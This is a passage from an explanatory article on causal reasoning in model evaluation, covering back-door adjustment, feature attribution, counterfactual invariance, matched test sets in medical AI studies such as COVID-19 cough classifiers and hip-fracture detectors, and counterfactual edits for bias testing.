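The effect is therefore 20 points, as in the table. Without adjustment, the tester would count 47 "cow" answers on the 50 grass photographs and 5 on the 50 sand photographs, a difference of 84 points. The unadjusted comparison uses the same averages within each species but weights them by P(z | a), the share of photographs with that background that show each species. This difference in weights accounts for the other 64 points.

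The formula is valid only if Z meets Judea Pearl's back-door criterion. Z must account for every common cause of the feature and the output. If one photographer took most of the grass pictures and stamped them with a logo, and the model responded to the logo, adjusting for species alone would attribute the logo's effect to the grass. Z must also not include anything that the feature affects. In the tree problem, the numbers determine the correct answer, so adjusting for the correct answer would remove the route that makes up the desired part of the total effect. The formula also requires overlap. If no camel in the data stands on grass, there are no examples from which to estimate E[f | grass, camel], however many photographs there are.

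Adjusting for every available variable is not a safe alternative. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an example in which adjusting for a variable with two separate causes creates a new association between those causes, and therefore between the feature and the outcome.

### The same formula in a common plot

Zhao and Hastie also point out that many analysts compute this formula when they draw a partial dependence plot, a graph of how a model's average output varies with one feature. The analyst sets the feature to the same value in every example, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. This averages over the natural distribution of the other features, P(z), as the back-door formula does.

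Whether the plot shows a causal effect depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the machine or the real world, a distinction Zhao (2024) makes in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*. Hidden confounders don't matter when explaining the machine, because its output depends only on its inputs and the analyst controls all of them. For the plot to show a causal effect in the real world, the other features must satisfy the back-door criterion and the model must predict well.

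Zhao and Hastie describe a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A plot of the model's predicted risk against asthma would correctly show that asthma lowers the prediction. Anyone who took the plot to show the effect of asthma on survival could send high-risk patients home.

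Even when measuring an input's effect on a model's output, the analyst must decide whether other features should change with that input. Suppose a loan model uses income but not education. Changing only the education entry on an applicant's form would not change their score. But if the applicant had spent more years in education, their income might have been higher, and so might their score. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show only direct effects, with the other features left at their existing values, and proposes a separate plot for total effects.

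Plots can also differ in the population they average over. Zhao explains that another common type, the accumulated local effects plot, averages only over examples whose feature value is already at or near a given value. For T, starting from the sand photographs, that average is 36 points, while partial dependence gives 20.

### Can an unused feature deserve credit?

Researchers disagree about a similar choice in feature attribution, which divides the credit for one prediction among the input's features. A popular method uses Shapley values, from game theory. It reveals the features to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The method must fill in the features it has not yet revealed, either with values from examples that match the revealed features (the observational version) or with values from all examples (the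 interventional version).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that simply returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match. When both are 1, the observational version works as follows:

1. Before it reveals anything, the expected output is ½.
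2. If it reveals x₂ first, x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The credit to x₂ is ½.
3. If it reveals x₁ first, the output is already 1, and x₂ adds nothing.
4. The average credit to x₂ is ¼, although the model never uses it.

The interventional version gives x₂ no credit, because the value of x₂ doesn't affect how x₁ is filled in. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this version is the right one, because the inputs cause the output inside the computer, however the things they represent are causally related outside it. They note that SHAP, a widely used program for these calculations, was in theory meant to compute the observational version but used the interventional one as an approximation, so its results were often right unintentionally.

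In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked the features by each method, and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. Replacing the features chosen by the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, so that ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant.

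In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one did. Their model, Lasso, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and the observational method spread the credit back over the group. The interventional method recovered more of the right genes when they switched to Elastic Net, a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Part of the observational method's advantage therefore came from the choice of model.

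The interventional version is better suited to measuring causal sensitivity, because the observational version can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues built a model of mortality without body mass index, and the observational version still gave body mass index credit because of its correlation with other features, even though changing it would not change any prediction. That credit could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using substitutes for a forbidden feature. The usual objection to the interventional version is that it mixes features from different examples, and so runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a person with a very large waist and a very low body weight. This is a real drawback, since a model's behaviour on such inputs may be irrelevant to its normal use. Chen and colleagues still prefer the interventional version for most work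 whose goal is to explain a model.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) also uses interventions. It measures how much a feature reveals about the real-world outcome when somebody sets other features to chosen values, and notes that this is harder to estimate than an ordinary association.

### Invariance on every input

Effects can cancel in an average, so a stricter requirement is that the output never changes. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let X(z) be the review that the critic would have written if the genre had been z and all else had been the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

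f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

with probability 1. Ordinary data contain only one of these reviews, because the critic saw only one film. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what pattern an invariant model must produce in ordinary data. It depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

If a critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, the label causes the text. This is the anti-causal case, because the model predicts a cause from its effect. An invariant model can use only the parts of the review that the genre does not affect. Those parts still reflect the rating, so if comedies get higher ratings, the model will predict higher ratings for them. But among reviews with the same true rating, its predictions must have the same distribution for every genre.

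In the causal-direction case, the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, and a model predicting those votes should not be influenced by whether the review is positive. Suppose people who review books are more cheerful than those who review clothes, and book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily. The type of product then confounds sentiment and helpfulness, and an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall.

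| How the feature Z and the label Y came to be linked | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same Y |
| The text causes the label, and Z and Y have a common cause | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The text causes the label, and the link comes from how examples entered the dataset | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same Y |

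The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", roughly meaning that once Z is known, the parts of the text that Z affects add no useful information about the label.

A tester who picks the wrong condition can reject a good model. The cow test is anti-causal, because the species determines what appears in the photograph. Model O ignores the background and meets the correct condition, because within each species it gives the same proportion of "cow" answers on grass and sand. But it fails the overall condition by 56 points.

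The choice also matters in training. Veitch and colleagues fitted BERT to clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal, and added a penalty for violating one of the conditions. With the correct penalty, changing the signal altered as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels. The lowest figure with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to help also reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal task, where they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap.

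### Why passing the condition is not enough

An invariant model must satisfy the right independence condition, but a model can satisfy that condition and still be far from invariant. Suppose a model answers "cow" for half the photographs on grass and half of those on sand. It may ignore the background, always answering "cow" for half the photographs and "camel" for the other half. Or it may answer "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand for half the photographs, and the reverse for the other half, so that switching the background would change every answer. If the backgrounds were assigned at random, the two models would produce the same counts.

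*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses a case of this kind, with two yes-or-no variables, to prove that independence alone does not limit how often the output would change. The observed frequencies can set a limit, however. If the model answered "cow" 90% of the time on both backgrounds, at most 20% of its answers could change with the background, because each change from "cow" to "camel" would need one in the other direction to keep the totals equal. Veitch and colleagues add that the condition is also insufficient because the data may lack some values of Z, or an unmeasured common cause may hide an effect.

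Perfect invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all the variables are discrete, an invariant function can almost always use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects all of them, the function must return the same output for every input. A film's genre could plausibly influence almost every sentence of a review, which would leave an invariant model with very little to use. Reporting how often and how far the output changes is therefore more useful for most evaluations.

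A tester who can edit the input does not need the independence condition and can simply compare the model's answers to both versions.

### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a good test of language understanding, no single word makes any label more likely than another. They call tasks with this property competency problems. The word "amazing", for example, can appear in praise, in sarcasm or after "not", so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

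They also show why real datasets tend to fall short. Suppose writers start from a balanced pool of examples but reject a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Then 1/(2 − r) of the remaining "amazing" examples are positive, which is two thirds if writers reject half of the negative ones. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes smaller biases detectable. With a threshold of two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times must have one label about 60% of the time to stand out from an even split, while 51% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

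Gardner and colleagues applied a much stricter threshold to the 28,000 different words in the SNLI sentence pairs. They found many biased words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", which were associated with the neutral label. They then gave a trained model single words as its entire input. The model's average confidence in the entailment label was 14.7 points higher for words strongly associated with it than for weakly associated ones. This suggests that the model had learned the associations, but one-word inputs are so unlike SNLI's sentence pairs that they are poor evidence of how much such words matter in a full sentence.

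Eisenstein objects that this definition puts "pizza" and "amazing" in the same category. Both may correlate with praise, but only "amazing" usually affects the sentiment. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult, so the correlation between "pizza" and praise is more likely to fail on new data.

Eisenstein also shows how unnatural a dataset would have to be to meet the requirement. In his miniature language, reviewers would have to like every dish equally, and half of all praise would have to take a form like "wasn't disappointing". A larger grammar would add more conditions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) calls the definition of Gardner and colleagues "every-word", which is fair because in practice it would flag nearly every word.

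The two sides have partly different goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue if the goal is only to classify film reviews, but they object to treating success with that clue as evidence of understanding. Yet a model that did not respond to "amazing" would read reviews poorly. Eisenstein advises concentrating on words that correlate with the label but could be changed without changing it, so his advice is a better guide to which sensitivities are faults.

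The concern about "amazing" is still valid, and a subgroup effect can capture it. Replacing "awful" with "amazing" should make the predicted sentiment more positive in sentences without negation and more negative after "not". A model that ignored "not" would show a large positive effect in both groups. If only one sentence in twenty contained a negation, the model's average effect over all sentences would be close to that of a model that handled negation correctly.

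### From features of the input to choices about the system

Recent proposals extend these ideas to language-model evaluation in general. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, recommend that evaluators draw a graph of which factors they believe influence which others. They offer three basic patterns: a known common cause, an intermediate step between cause and effect, and an association whose source is unknown. They argue that even a rough graph exposes assumptions that other researchers can dispute. For instance, if a graph places the wording of a prompt between the underlying problem and the model's response, the evaluator has to decide whether to hold the wording fixed. Their position paper does not test whether drawing graphs leads to better evaluations.

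Frauen and colleagues intervene on the choice of model instead of the input. Their estimand is E[Y(a)], the average outcome if every query had gone to model a. In the back-door formula, the query replaces the species and the choice of model replaces the background. The formula would correct a comparison in which a large model looks worse because it receives harder queries, provided that the logs record everything that influenced both the routing and the result. Frauen and colleagues consider whether the logs are that complete an open question.

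Frauen and colleagues also separate two problems that evaluators often confuse. Estimation means getting a precise answer from limited data, so more data helps. Identifiability concerns whether the answer can be worked out from that kind of data at all. Suppose an AI judge scores long responses higher, with no human ratings for comparison. A million more judgements would give a more precise estimate of how the judge scores responses, but not of what users prefer. Frauen and colleagues recommend combining many AI judgements with a small sample of human ones to correct the bias, although they say it is still unclear how much this improves evaluations in practice.

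## Can existing test data be adjusted to remove confounding?

A tester who cannot edit an input can sometimes still control for a confounder by selecting or reweighting the test examples. This is usually necessary with medical data. For example, nobody can turn a recorded cough into the one the same person would have had without the infection. But a tester can compare infected and uninfected people who have the same symptoms, and check whether the model still distinguishes them.

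Matching means discarding examples until the people with and without the disease have the same mix of symptoms. Stratifying means scoring the model separately on each group of people with the same symptoms, then averaging the scores. Reweighting keeps every example but counts some more than others until the mixes match. All three follow the logic of the back-door adjustment formula, with the disease as the feature and the symptoms as the confounder.

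Medical studies often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is in the test set, so it stays about the same if a tester discards healthy people at random.

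### A matched comparison, step by step

The proportions in this example come from Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. For every 1,000 people in their sample, the numbers were:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 334 | 175 |
| No symptoms | 13 | 478 |

Suppose a classifier detects only whether a person has any symptoms, and answers "infected" if so.

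1. Score it on everyone. It catches 334 of the 347 infected people (96%) and clears 478 of the 653 uninfected (73%). For a yes-or-no classifier, the AUC is the average of these two rates, which is 0.85.
2. Divide the people into those with symptoms and those without.
3. Find the smaller class in each group. With symptoms, it is the 175 uninfected people. Without symptoms, it is the 13 infected people.
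4. Keep all of the smaller class and a random sample of the same size from the larger one. This leaves 175 + 175 people with symptoms and 13 + 13 without, or 376 in total.
5. Score the classifier again. It catches 175 of 188 infected people (93%) but clears only 13 of 188 uninfected ones (7%), so its AUC is 0.50.

The whole of the original 0.85, beyond what guessing would give, came from the link between symptoms and infection in this sample.

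Stratifying gives the same result, because the classifier gives the same answer to everyone in a group. Reweighting assigns each person the weight P(z) / P(z | y), where z is their symptom group and y is whether they are infected. About 49% of the whole sample but only 3.7% of the infected have no symptoms, so each of the 13 infected people without symptoms counts as about 13 people. A few unusual recordings among them could change the result a lot.

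The methods can also describe different populations. In this example, 93% of the matched people have symptoms, compared with 51% of the original sample, so the matched score mostly describes people with symptoms. Reweighting lets the tester choose the proportion of people with symptoms.

### Detecting COVID-19 from the voice

By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues had found 93 papers reporting that a classifier could detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. Of these, 44 reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.90. To find out whether such a test could work as a public health tool, the British government collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive in a laboratory. Each person read out a sentence, exhaled sharply three times, and coughed once and then three times.

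The volunteers came from Test and Trace, the National Health Service's testing programme, which mostly tested people with symptoms, and from REACT-1, a survey that tested a random sample of the population. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that Test and Trace at first invited people to the study only after a positive result, and that by late November 2021 it had supplied 13,035 infected people and 962 uninfected ones. REACT-1 had supplied 164 infected people and 22,857 uninfected ones.

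Both infection and symptoms therefore made a person more likely to be in the study, which strengthened the correlation between them. It was 0.66 in the sample, but would be 0.15 in an illustrative general population where 2% of people are infected. A classifier that could detect the sound of a blocked nose or a sore throat would do well in this sample without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

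SSAST, a neural network first trained on about two million general audio clips, gave the best results when used on recordings of the spoken sentence. With a random split into training and test data, its AUC was 0.846. Coppock and colleagues then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. They matched on recruitment source, gender, ten-year age band, asthma, cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and whether the person had any symptom. On this set the AUC was 0.619.

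These two figures come from separately trained versions of the network, so the training data could explain part of the drop. The fairer comparison uses one version, which scored 0.800 on a test set that included unfamiliar places and first languages and 0.619 on the matched set, still a large drop. It scored 0.621 on matched recordings from people who joined later. Matching barely changed the ranking of the study's three audio classifiers. The top two swapped places on the matched set, but they were only 0.004 apart, and the weakest stayed last.

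COVID-19 also causes symptoms that change the voice, so matching on symptoms removes part of the infection's real effect. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, because people can report a cough on a questionnaire and don't need a neural network to detect it. The 0.62 therefore measures what the recording adds for people with the same reported symptoms, not the total effect of COVID-19 on the voice.

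### The comparison with a symptom checker

To see how the test might perform in ordinary use, the team sampled people from the test data to resemble the general population. In the main version, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, and the two groups were matched in age and evenly split between men and women. A standard classifier that used only symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio network. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.787.

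That last gain is statistically significant, so the recordings did add some information. Whether it would be worth having depends on the costs of mistakes. Coppock and colleagues measured the benefit in infections prevented per test. If π is the share of people infected, R the number of infections prevented by isolating one of them, and ε the cost of isolating anyone, a simple version of their formula is:

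benefit = π × (share of infected people caught) × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (share of uninfected people flagged) × ε

Suppose 2% of people are infected, R is 1, and the test flags everyone with symptoms, so it catches 65% of the infected and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The net benefit is equivalent to preventing about nine infections per 1,000 tests if ε is 0.02, but if ε is 0.2, the harm from needless isolation outweighs the benefit. Coppock and colleagues compared the symptom checker with the combined version over a range of such values, and neither was always better.

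They also tried another research group's data. In a similar simulated population, the symptom checker had a larger lead, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.68 for audio.

### Hip fractures and the hospital's routine

X-rays can contain information about how a hospital handles its patients. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, a neural network identified the scanner model perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and often predicted correctly whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, but a model using only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the department, reached 0.89.

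The researchers then built smaller test sets from the 207 test images with fractures and about as many without. For each fracture, a program picked the most similar remaining patient without one, matching on more variables for each successive test set.

| Test set | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| Fracture-free images chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and gender | 0.76 |
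| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 0.52 |

The random sample shows that the smaller test set did not itself lower the score. The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have been no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it was predicting fractures mainly from the patient and hospital variables. Matching only on age and gender, as some earlier studies did, would not have revealed this.

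Badgeley and colleagues applied the same check to a fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built with data from Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both on a random sample and after full matching. That detector first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail than the New York network, whose images were shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. It was also trained on twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures, while the New York network had only 572 fracture images. The New York network's failure is therefore poor evidence about fracture detectors in general. However, the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so that test was less demanding.

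### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Years after these studies, researchers still publish high scores from data in which the confounding remains. In *SympCoughNet*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025) used the British recordings to build a network that takes both a cough and the person's list of symptoms. They split the data so that each part had the same ratio of infected to uninfected people, which doesn't weaken the link between infection and symptoms, and the network's AUC was 0.947. Pigoli and colleagues had reached 0.95 on a random split of the earlier recordings with a simple model that used only symptoms and personal details, without sound. The 0.947 therefore doesn't show how much the coughs contributed.

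*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 studies and pools the results of seven, which gave an AUC of 0.954. The review compares results by type of algorithm, sample size and region, but not by whether a study had controlled for symptoms, recording device or clinic, and it gives no evidence that the seven studies did so.

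There are several reasons to doubt the pooled figure. Sahoo and colleagues judged patient selection to be at high risk of bias in ten of the 14 studies and at unclear risk in the other four. One of the seven pooled studies compared people who had tuberculosis with healthy people, so a model could do well by detecting any illness that affects the cough. Another combined recordings from a noise-isolated facility and a noisy setting, so background noise would be a confounder if tuberculosis was more common in one of them. A third enrolled only tuberculosis patients, and its title describes a "cough detection algorithm" for monitoring recovery, which is a different task from diagnosis. Smaller studies also tended to report higher accuracy, and there were strong signs of publication bias. Sahoo and colleagues call for larger studies in real clinics before anyone adopts the technology.

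Later work that looked for confounding found much lower scores. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, trained models on three public cough datasets. The highest AUC within any one dataset was 0.76, and AUC often fell below 0.6 when models were tested on the other datasets.

One of the three sets, CODA, has recordings from several countries, with different phones and tuberculosis rates. Zhang and colleagues closely copied the best entry in a public competition on this data, which had balanced the training examples only by whether the person had tuberculosis. When a country's tuberculosis rate was ten percentage points higher, the model's average predicted probability of the disease was about 12 points higher for people without it and 13 points higher for people with it. Each country provides only one data point, but the pattern suggests that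 the model was partly recognising where a recording came from.

They then balanced the training data by country as well, used a simpler network, removed high-frequency sound and cut away the background around each cough. The 12 and 13 points both fell to about 3. They made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the balancing.

### Missing variables and missing people

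Matching can adjust only for recorded variables. In the British study, the model that used only symptoms and personal details still scored 0.59 on Pigoli and colleagues' matched set, close to the 0.60 of a simple audio classifier. The matching had left out fatigue, headache and loss of smell, among other symptoms, which may explain why the first model's score stayed above 0.5. The audio classifier could also have been detecting some of these symptoms.

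Coppock and colleagues tried to detect unrecorded confounders. They replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any sound specific to COVID-19. The simple audio classifier's AUC on the matched set fell from 0.60 to 0.55. They took the remaining 0.05 above chance as a sign of some other difference between the groups, possibly in where people made the recordings, but called the evidence inconclusive.

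Matching also fails without overlap. If a group contains only infected people, there is no one to match them with, and the whole group drops out. In the British data up to November 2021, both members of a pair had to come from the same recruitment source. Test and Trace had 962 uninfected people and REACT-1 had 164 infected people, so at most 1,126 pairs were possible among 37,018 people.

According to Pigoli and colleagues, all of these rare people were put in the test set, so in the remaining training data everyone from Test and Trace was infected and everyone from REACT-1 was not. Coppock and colleagues retrained SSAST on data matched for age, gender and several symptoms, but its score on the matched test rose only from 0.619 to 0.635. They could not match the training data on recruitment source, so any audible difference between the sources was still a perfect cue to infection. Neither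 paper rules out that a network trained on better data could learn more from the voice.

Discarding people also makes a score less precise. The 95% interval for SSAST's AUC was 0.016 wide on the random test set and 0.050 wide on the matched one. The wider interval is still narrow enough to show a fall from 0.80 to 0.62, but it would be too wide to detect a difference of 0.02 between two models. Reweighting keeps everyone in the test set, but it improves precision little if a few people receive most of the weight.

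The best remedy is to plan for matching before collecting the data. Pigoli and colleagues advise researchers to watch for imbalances during recruitment and try harder to enrol the missing groups, such as people with symptoms who test negative. A Zambian dataset that Zhang and colleagues used avoids one confounder by design, because researchers often recorded the same coughs on several devices at once. The person, the cough and the diagnosis are the same on each device, so any difference in a model's answers must come from the recording.

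### When a correlated cue is useful

A hospital may reasonably object that it doesn't care why a model works. If patients who are imaged on a certain scanner have more fractures, and will continue to, using that fact improves predictions. Badgeley and colleagues accept this argument for a system that makes decisions by itself.

The researchers are more worried about a model that advises a doctor. The doctor already knows that the patient is old and has fallen, and may treat the model's warning as independent evidence when it partly reflects the same facts. To simulate this, they combined the image model's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A model that learned from the image and the details together reached 0.86. Including the hospital variables raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.91. In this simulation, counting the same evidence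 twice lowered the AUC only slightly, and the doctor still did better with the image model than without it.

The cue is more dangerous if the model is used in a new place. Zhang and colleagues agree that the local rate of tuberculosis is useful information, but they warn that with one fixed threshold, the model that tracked each country's rate would flag nearly everyone in a high-rate country and almost no one in a low-rate one. A clinic that knows its local rate can give it to the model directly and update it when it changes, which it cannot do if the model infers the rate from the sound of the phone.

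A buyer who is confident that the correlation will hold should therefore test the model, without matching, on the mix of patients it will be used on, and compare it with the cheapest source of the same information. In the British study, a questionnaire did slightly better than the recordings. Coppock and colleagues note that audio could still have an advantage where monitoring has to be passive or people have a reason to misreport their symptoms.

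## Can an input be edited so that only one thing changes?

A tester can change one word of a text, but one word usually carries several pieces of information. Replacing "Emily" with "Ahmed" in a job application changes the applicant's apparent sex, and probably their apparent ethnicity and religion. Testers make counterfactual pairs by hand or with fixed rules, language models or image generators, and these methods differ in what they hold constant.

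### Edits by hand

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers, usually the ones who had built the dataset, slightly altered test examples so that the correct answer changed. An original and its altered versions form a contrast set. One example pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face each other in one of the pictures. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. The photographs and the other words stay the same, so any cue in them now points to the wrong answer.

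The editors did this for ten datasets, usually at one to three minutes per example. Models that were among the best at the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples across all ten. To check whether the edited examples were just harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models on the same four.

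A stricter score, called contrast consistency, counts a set as correct only if the model gets every version right. For film reviews, each set had one positive and one negative version, and BERT got both right in 77.8% of sets. It scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits, which together imply that it almost never got both wrong. It therefore gave both versions the same verdict in about 22% of sets.

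A program that works out the grammar of sentences had the second-lowest consistency, after one reading test. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase that starts at "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The program got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, so it was mostly basing its choice on the words before "with".

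Most of the film edits were less precise than changing "Two" to "Three". In one review, the gags went from copious to hilarious, the premise from promising to perfect, and the film from failing to connect with its audience to connecting deeply. If a model's prediction changes, any of these edits could be the cause. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can reveal a fault in a model but can't show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

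Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected similar edits from crowd workers, mainly for training. They asked the workers to reverse the verdict of a film review while keeping the review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers then trained five kinds of model on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on 488 other original reviews and the revised versions of those 488.

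| Model | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| ELMo with an LSTM | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% |

The support vector machine and the naive Bayes classifier, which only weigh individual words, fell to about the level of guessing. BERT lost 5.2 points. The ranking hardly changed. The support vector machine and the Bi-LSTM swapped places, but they had been only 0.7 points apart.

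Later results also show much larger drops for the older methods. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), which trained models on a different set of reviews, a support vector machine fell from 87.5% on ordinary reviews to 46.1% on revised ones, while Longformer, a language model for long texts, fell only from 97.5% to 93.4%. Small models can still do poorly on other tasks. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, found that ELECTRA-small dropped from nearly 90% on SNLI to 75% on a contrast set, then recovered to nearly 90% after training on a few contrast examples. As with the HANS retraining, the model may have recovered partly by learning how the edits tend to look.

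Human edits leave recognisable traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A support vector machine trained only on revised reviews was 91.2% accurate on other revised reviews but 58.3% accurate on originals, so the revisions had patterns of their own.

Two workers who revised the same review also tended to edit different places. The places they edited overlapped by 25.5% on average, where 100% would mean a perfect match. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. The instruction "Make this review positive" can therefore be followed in many ways, and a model may respond differently to each.

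### Rules and rewriting models

Editing by a fixed rule gives the tester the most control over the words. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that appends one phrase to a patient's case, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services," and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. However, the original case doesn't mention insurance, so the two versions differ in length and in whether they mention insurance, as well as in the patient's status. Comparing the uninsured version with an equally long insured one would remove most of the unintended differences.

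Rules work less well when the feature appears throughout the text. Kaushik and colleagues describe an early program that swapped "he" and "she" but left names unchanged, even where both referred to the same person. A text about John could then call him "she", and a model might respond to the mismatch.

A language model can make the name, pronouns and grammar agree, but it may also tidy the prose. To guard against this, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instructs the editing model to leave even awkward phrasing alone and lets it declare an edit impossible. A second model judges each rewrite. Five automatic checks follow, including whether the gender markers agree with the edit and whether the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. A 100-word biography could still lose 25 words or gain 30 and pass the length check. For mathematics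 questions, where the feature is a sentence stating somebody's opinion, the pipeline replaces or deletes that sentence, so those edits are exact.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to produce simplistic changes. They allow larger edits, which read more naturally but give a model more differences to respond to. Generated edits can also be too obvious. When *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to write contrast sets, models often scored higher on them than on the original test, so such sets may be too easy to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut.

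### Is there one "effect of gender"?

A tester who wants to know whether a model scores job applicants differently by gender could change the pronouns, the title, the first name, or a line that reads "Gender: male". But a first name also suggests age and ethnicity, and an explicit line may suggest that gender matters to the decision.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of an operation that different surgeons perform with different skill. Let Y(a, k) be a patient's outcome if they receive treatment a in version k. The patient has a single outcome under surgery only if

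Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

VanderWeele calls this condition treatment variation irrelevance. If it fails, "the effect of surgery" is ambiguous until someone specifies the surgeon. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses the term compound treatment for a treatment that can be implemented in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity".

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because a variable such as gender has to be expressed in particular words. They accept that replacing "male" with "female" is a precise intervention on the text. Testers can measure its effect on the output as exactly as they like, but it is doubtful that this is the effect of gender.

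They draw three possible remedies from the medical literature:

1. Narrow the question to one version, such as the effect of changing the pronouns.
2. Try many versions and show that the effect is about the same in all of them.
3. Average over the versions, and state how much weight each one gets.

Averaging makes sense if the user can't choose the version. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result of surgery, and a health service can't send everyone to its best surgeon.

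If a tester averages the effects of several edits, the result depends on how they weight each edit. Suppose that changing an applicant from male to female lowers a model's score by 1 point when the tester edits the pronouns, 2 points when they edit the title and 9 points when they edit the first name. With equal weights, the average is 4 points. If 80% of real applications reveal gender only by the name, 10% only by the pronouns and 10% only by the title, weighting the edits by those shares gives 7.5 points. Neither average shows how much of the 9 points comes from the ethnicity or age that the names suggest. To separate those effects, the tester would need pairs of male and female names that people associate with the same age and ethnicity.

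Yang and colleagues use a version of the third remedy, comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase. In one medical test, the paraphrases changed a model's answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender did.

### Rewriting twice

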